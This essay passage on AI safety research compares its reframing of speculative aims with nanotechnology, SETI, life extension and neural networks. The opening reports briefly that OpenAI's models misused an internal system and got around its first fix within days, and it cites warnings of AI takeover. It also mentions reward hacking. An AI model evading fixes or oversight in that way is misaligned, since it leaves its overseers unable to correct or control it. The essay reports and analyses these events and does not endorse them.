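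A better answer is that researchers may be able to try again, so the first serious failure need not be fatal. But the researchers who rely on this answer also see limits to it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to break down once they are. He also thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that political will, international coordination and heavy investment could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. His view and Greenblatt's give some support to the critics who wanted more attention to institutions.

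Events later in 2026 tested the idea that people can learn from AI failures. As the optimists would expect, OpenAI survived its models' misuse of its internal system and had a chance to fix the flaws, but the models got around its first fix within days. Christiano, who had argued in 2022 that people could learn a great deal from such failures, was warning by November of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. His two positions are consistent, since people can learn from every failure and still learn too slowly to prevent a takeover.

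## Earlier fields that restated speculative aims to gain acceptance

The charges of dilution against AI safety are hard to settle while the field is changing so fast, but some older fields have existed long enough for the effects of restating their aims to be clearer. Molecular nanotechnology, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, life extension and neural networks all began with an aim that many scientists in neighbouring fields thought far-fetched, and all later acquired a more modest description or a new name. For each, one can ask what people first wanted, how they or others restated it, who got the money and standing, and whether the original aim survived.

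### What a funder of AI safety found

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked into such histories early on. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017), who had previously run MIRI, studied young fields that philanthropists had tried to enlarge. He chose them partly because they resembled AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016. His main finding was that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. In bioethics, he estimated, $10–20 million between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s probably did much to move authority over medical ethics from doctors to a new profession. Doctors had given the subject almost no attention. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in it, but 84% of schools did by 1984.

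Two of Muehlhauser's cases, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, went badly. Cryonics is the freezing of people whom medicine can't save, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. In both cases, advocates sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of established scientists in neighboring fields, who might have supplied recruits and grants. Those scientists resented the attention and kept the newcomers out. According to a cryonicist's account, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased, cryobiologists changed their societies' by-laws to block cryonicists from joining, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and urged California's funeral board to investigate cryonicists and shut them down.

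Gieryn (1983) coined the term "boundary-work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* to describe how scientists attribute selected qualities to science to draw a line between it and a rival activity. Scientists gain authority, careers and freedom from political interference this way, and they redraw the line as their needs change.

Michael Jordan's complaint about believers in the singularity was boundary-work of this kind. Restating AI risk as machine learning problems was an attempt to get the work onto the accepted side of that boundary, and the history of cryonics suggests that this was sensible. But Muehlhauser was very unsure whether better manners would have helped the cryonicists. Both fields may have stayed small because their central claims are doubtful.

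### Nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described molecular assemblers, devices that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. According to Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, Drexler expected assemblers to build anything with absolute precision, give people near-immortality and open up the solar system. He also wrote that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" threatened life on Earth, so the book is closely related to the original argument about AI risk. Drexler called the subject nanotechnology and made the word famous, though the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for precision machining.

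Other people then restated the aim in terms of size. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in January 2000, covered work on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, whatever its purpose, including catalysts, coatings, parts of computer chips and stain-resistant clothing. The initiative had about $460 million in its first year and has since spent more than $40 billion. Most of that went to chemists, physicists and materials scientists, many of whom had worked at that scale before anyone called it nanotechnology.

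Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was a leading advocate of the initiative. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and said it started his work in the field. By 2001 he was arguing in *Scientific American* that assemblers could not exist. Drexler challenged him in an open letter, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that letter with three more on 1 December 2003.

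Smalley's objection was chemical: a machine that placed atoms one by one would need many tiny fingers around each atom, and these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes position molecules without them. Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He said that the known ones work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes, to bring molecules together in a chosen orientation. Smalley thought that this would usually produce the wrong reaction and could reliably control very few reactions, but neither man had an experiment that could settle the dispute.

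The letters are also boundary-work. Smalley contrasted "real chemistry" with Drexler's "pretend world", and he had a practical reason to separate them, because he believed talk of dangers threatened public support for the research. He had just read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half of the writers assumed self-replicating robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler thought calming people with false claims of impossibility would eventually backfire.

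Two days after the letters appeared, President Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. (Muehlhauser treats this as the start of the initiative, but it began earlier.) An earlier version of the bill had included a study of molecular manufacturing, the term Drexler was using by then because "nanotechnology" covered so much else. The final law replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists were already doing. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that the politicians had Drexler's vision in mind when they voted for the money. If so, his speculative aim helped to raise the money, though he was largely excluded from it.

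A committee of the National Research Council reviewed Drexler's ideas in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what the systems he proposed would be able to do, and recommended experiments. No large programme followed. Drexler had argued that scattered projects in chemistry and protein engineering were progress towards his goal but could never reach it without a coordinated effort, and researchers in the restated field had no reason to organise one.

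### The search for extraterrestrial intelligence

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, looks for signs of other civilisations, mostly by listening for radio signals. In 1971 NASA studied a plan for a thousand large radio dishes, but it would have cost $10 billion. NASA began funding more modest design work in 1975. Stephen Garber's chapter in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015) recounts the political opposition that followed. Senator William Proxmire gave the programme a mock award for wasting public money in 1978 and had its funding cut off three years later. The astronomer Carl Sagan persuaded him to drop his opposition, and the funding was restored. In 1990 a congressman objected to spending millions on finding aliens, saying that tabloids reported them for 75 cents.

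NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence already had the bland name Microwave Observing Project. In 1992 NASA renamed it the High-Resolution Microwave Survey and moved it from the life sciences division to the solar system exploration division. The search began on 12 October and was meant to last ten years and cost $100 million. Less than a year later, in September 1993, Senator Richard Bryan, who had refused to meet anyone from the project, won a late vote to cancel it and announced the end of the "Martian-hunting season".

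Garber blames the federal deficit, the ease of joking about the search, and its lack of supporters, none of which a dull name changed. At about $12 million a year, the search was too small to have big contractors who would lobby for it, and neither biologists nor astronomers regarded it as theirs. The science was not the main problem, since two National Academy of Sciences reports had judged it worthwhile.

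Private donors then funded part of the search. The SETI Institute, a non-profit in California, raised $7.5 million to keep the targeted half going until mid-1995, and Paul Allen of Microsoft later gave $25 million towards a new telescope array. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner promised $100 million over ten years for Breakthrough Listen. The astronomer Jill Tarter said in Nextgov's *Congress Is Quietly Nudging NASA to Look for Aliens* (2018) that SETI had become "the four-letter S-word" at NASA. Although Congress had forbidden the research for only one year, NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of SETI Institute* (2019) found officials unsure, 25 years later, whether the ban explained why the agency had funded so little of it. According to the same audit, the SETI Institute then held 85 NASA awards, worth about $81 million, for research and teaching on other subjects.

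Tarter had coined "technosignatures" in 2007, by analogy with "biosignatures", the chemical traces of life that astronomers hope to find on other planets. In January 2018 she proposed dropping the name "SETI". According to *'Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence' Needs a New Name, SETI Pioneer Says*, she argued that the name was inaccurate as well as awkward, because nobody can define intelligence or detect it from a distance, so astronomers look for technology as a proxy. The new term also covers things other than messages, such as mirrors that cool a planet.

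The change of name seems to have helped. A House bill that year proposed $10 million a year for technosignatures. It didn't become law, but NASA held a workshop in anticipation and then invited proposals on the subject. Wright (2019), in *Searches for Technosignatures*, reports a NASA official's personal view that the new term "doesn't provoke as many antibodies" at the agency as "SETI" does.

*Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) lists 11 NASA grants for technosignatures between 1994 and 2024, worth $4.2 million in total, or 0.0007% of the agency's budget. Wright had counted only four by early 2019, so if the two counts follow the same rules, grants have become much more frequent since then, after almost none before. In 2022 NASA narrowed one of its main calls for proposals. Technosignature proposals now had to show that they focused on advancing exoplanet science, the study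 of planets around other stars, which again excluded astronomers who only wanted to find a civilisation.

The original aim survived all this, because the people who chose the new word still wanted to find aliens and said so. Private money kept the work going, but the field trained and kept few researchers. According to Wright, by 2019 only five people in the United States had ever earned a doctorate in the physical sciences mainly for work on SETI, and only two of them were still astronomers.

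### Life extension

People have long sold supposed ways to stop ageing, and by the 1990s American clinics were offering hormones as "anti-ageing medicine". The British researcher Aubrey de Grey had a more serious plan to list the kinds of damage that build up in the body and repair each one. In 2004 he suggested that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60.

Biologists who studied ageing publicly rejected both the anti-ageing products on sale and de Grey's programme. In 2002, 51 of them endorsed a statement that nothing on the market had been shown to slow human ageing. Three years later, 28 researchers wrote in the journal *EMBO Reports* that de Grey's programme commanded no respect among informed scientists. Like Smalley, they had funding to protect, but they were right that the hormones had not been shown to slow ageing.

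Some of the same people were restating the aim. S. Jay Olshansky, who helped write the 2002 statement, proposed with three colleagues in 2006 that the United States spend $3 billion a year on slowing ageing by about seven years. They called the expected benefit to health and the economy a "longevity dividend". In 2007 the Buck Institute in California won a $25 million federal grant for "geroscience", the study of how ageing causes disease. The field's usual goal is a longer "healthspan", the years a person lives in good health, and its supporters often add that they are not trying to make anyone immortal.

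The laboratory work changed less than the language. In 2009 a federally funded programme measuring lifespan found that the drug rapamycin extended the lives of mice that started it at about the equivalent of age 60 in people. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. A drug that slows the process behind cancer, heart disease and dementia should extend both life and healthy life, so researchers could pursue a large part of the original aim of longer life while describing their work as extending healthy life.

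The restatement was also needed to run a trial. Regulators approve drugs for diseases, and ageing isn't officially one. In 2015 Nir Barzilai and colleagues proposed a trial called TAME to the US Food and Drug Administration. About 3,000 older people would take either metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, or a placebo, and the researchers would record how long it took each person to develop another major disease of old age or die. The agency was receptive. But metformin is out of patent, so no company stood to profit. By 2024 the trial still hadn't begun because it was tens of millions of dollars short.

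Investors put far more money into companies that might own a treatment. Google founded Calico in 2013, and a year later Calico and the drug company AbbVie agreed to invest up to $1.5 billion together. Altos Labs, which works on rejuvenating cells, started in 2022 with $3 billion. A $101 million prize announced in 2023 has "healthspan" in its name, but to win it a team must restore at least ten years' worth of lost muscle, brain and immune function in older people, which sounds much like what de Grey wanted. The first aim therefore survives in part, since slowing ageing is now respectable even though living to 1,000 is not.

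### Neural networks

In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network designed by Frank Rosenblatt, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. At the time it could learn to tell left from right. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 the limits of what a single layer of such units could compute, and much of the funding went to other research. Interest returned in 1986 with backpropagation, a way of training several layers at once, and faded again in the 1990s, when other methods had clearer mathematics and often better results. By the early 2000s researchers struggled to publish work on neural networks at the main conferences.

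Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks, with modest support from a Canadian research institute from 2004. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train networks with many layers by preparing one layer at a time. The group began calling such networks "deep". In 2007 the organisers of a leading conference rejected the group's proposal for a workshop on deep learning, so the group held an unofficial one nearby. Some histories call the name a deliberate rebranding. It was at least convenient, but it also described a real technical difference, since most earlier networks had only one or two hidden layers.

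The name "deep learning" got neural network researchers a hearing, and they then beat other methods on tests that other people had set. In 2012 a network by Hinton and two students entered ImageNet, a photograph recognition contest in which a program could make five guesses for each picture. It missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Within months Google had paid $44 million for the three men's new company, which had no products. The winning network was trained by backpropagation, with much more data and faster chips than earlier networks, and without the layer-by-layer preparation that had started the revival.

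In deep learning, the people who restated the aim also received the funding and the prizes. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Hinton shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Progress toward the original aim has gone further than anyone could reasonably have predicted in 2006. Neural networks can now interpret images, hold conversations and produce text, and researchers now study whether any of them is conscious.

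### When a restated aim survives

| Field | Who restated the aim | Where most of the money went | What happened to the first aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Mainly scientists and officials who did not share it | Chemistry, physics and materials science | Marginal |
| SETI | The people who held it | Private donors kept it going, with little from NASA | Intact but small |
| Life extension | Biologists who shared part of it | Companies | Moderate version respectable, extreme version not |
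| Neural networks | The people who held it | The same people, then the whole industry | Largely achieved |

Whether a field's original aim survives restatement seems to depend more on who controls the field than on the wording. The people who renamed SETI and neural networks still had their original aims, and those aims lasted. In nanotechnology, scientists with other aims took over the name, and Drexler had to find a new one. AI safety is somewhere in between. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who helped restate the problems in 2016, still talk publicly about losing control of AI, but they no longer decide what most people in the field work on.

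A restatement also works better if success at the new problem is a step towards the original one. A network that recognises photographs better is progress towards a machine that can see, and a drug that delays several diseases at once has probably slowed ageing. In nanotechnology, by contrast, making better trousers does not bring researchers closer to building a molecular assembler. By this measure, some of the restated AI problems look better than others. Research on reward hacking has led back to the question of machines that reason about their overseers, while research on imperceptible changes to images has mostly led to more research on such changes.

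Nanotechnology is the most worrying precedent, because Drexler warned about the technology he was proposing. Governments funded it for its promise, and its leading scientists treated the warning as a threat to their funding. The comparison is limited because AI companies are building the technology they were warned about, whereas no one has built an assembler, and Smalley may have been right to reassure children about the danger.

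These four cases don't establish a general rule. They were chosen because they are famous, and a field that restated its aim and then vanished would be hard to find. Four cases are also too few to separate the effect of a restatement from the simplest explanation, which is that neural networks worked and assemblers may be impossible. The verdicts depend on when they are made, since anyone judging neural networks in 2000 would have grouped them with cryonics.

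The founders of all four fields wanted to build or find something, so everyone would know if they succeeded. The people who first worried about AI wanted to prevent a catastrophe, and if none comes, it may be impossible to tell whether their work prevented one or the danger was never as great as they thought.
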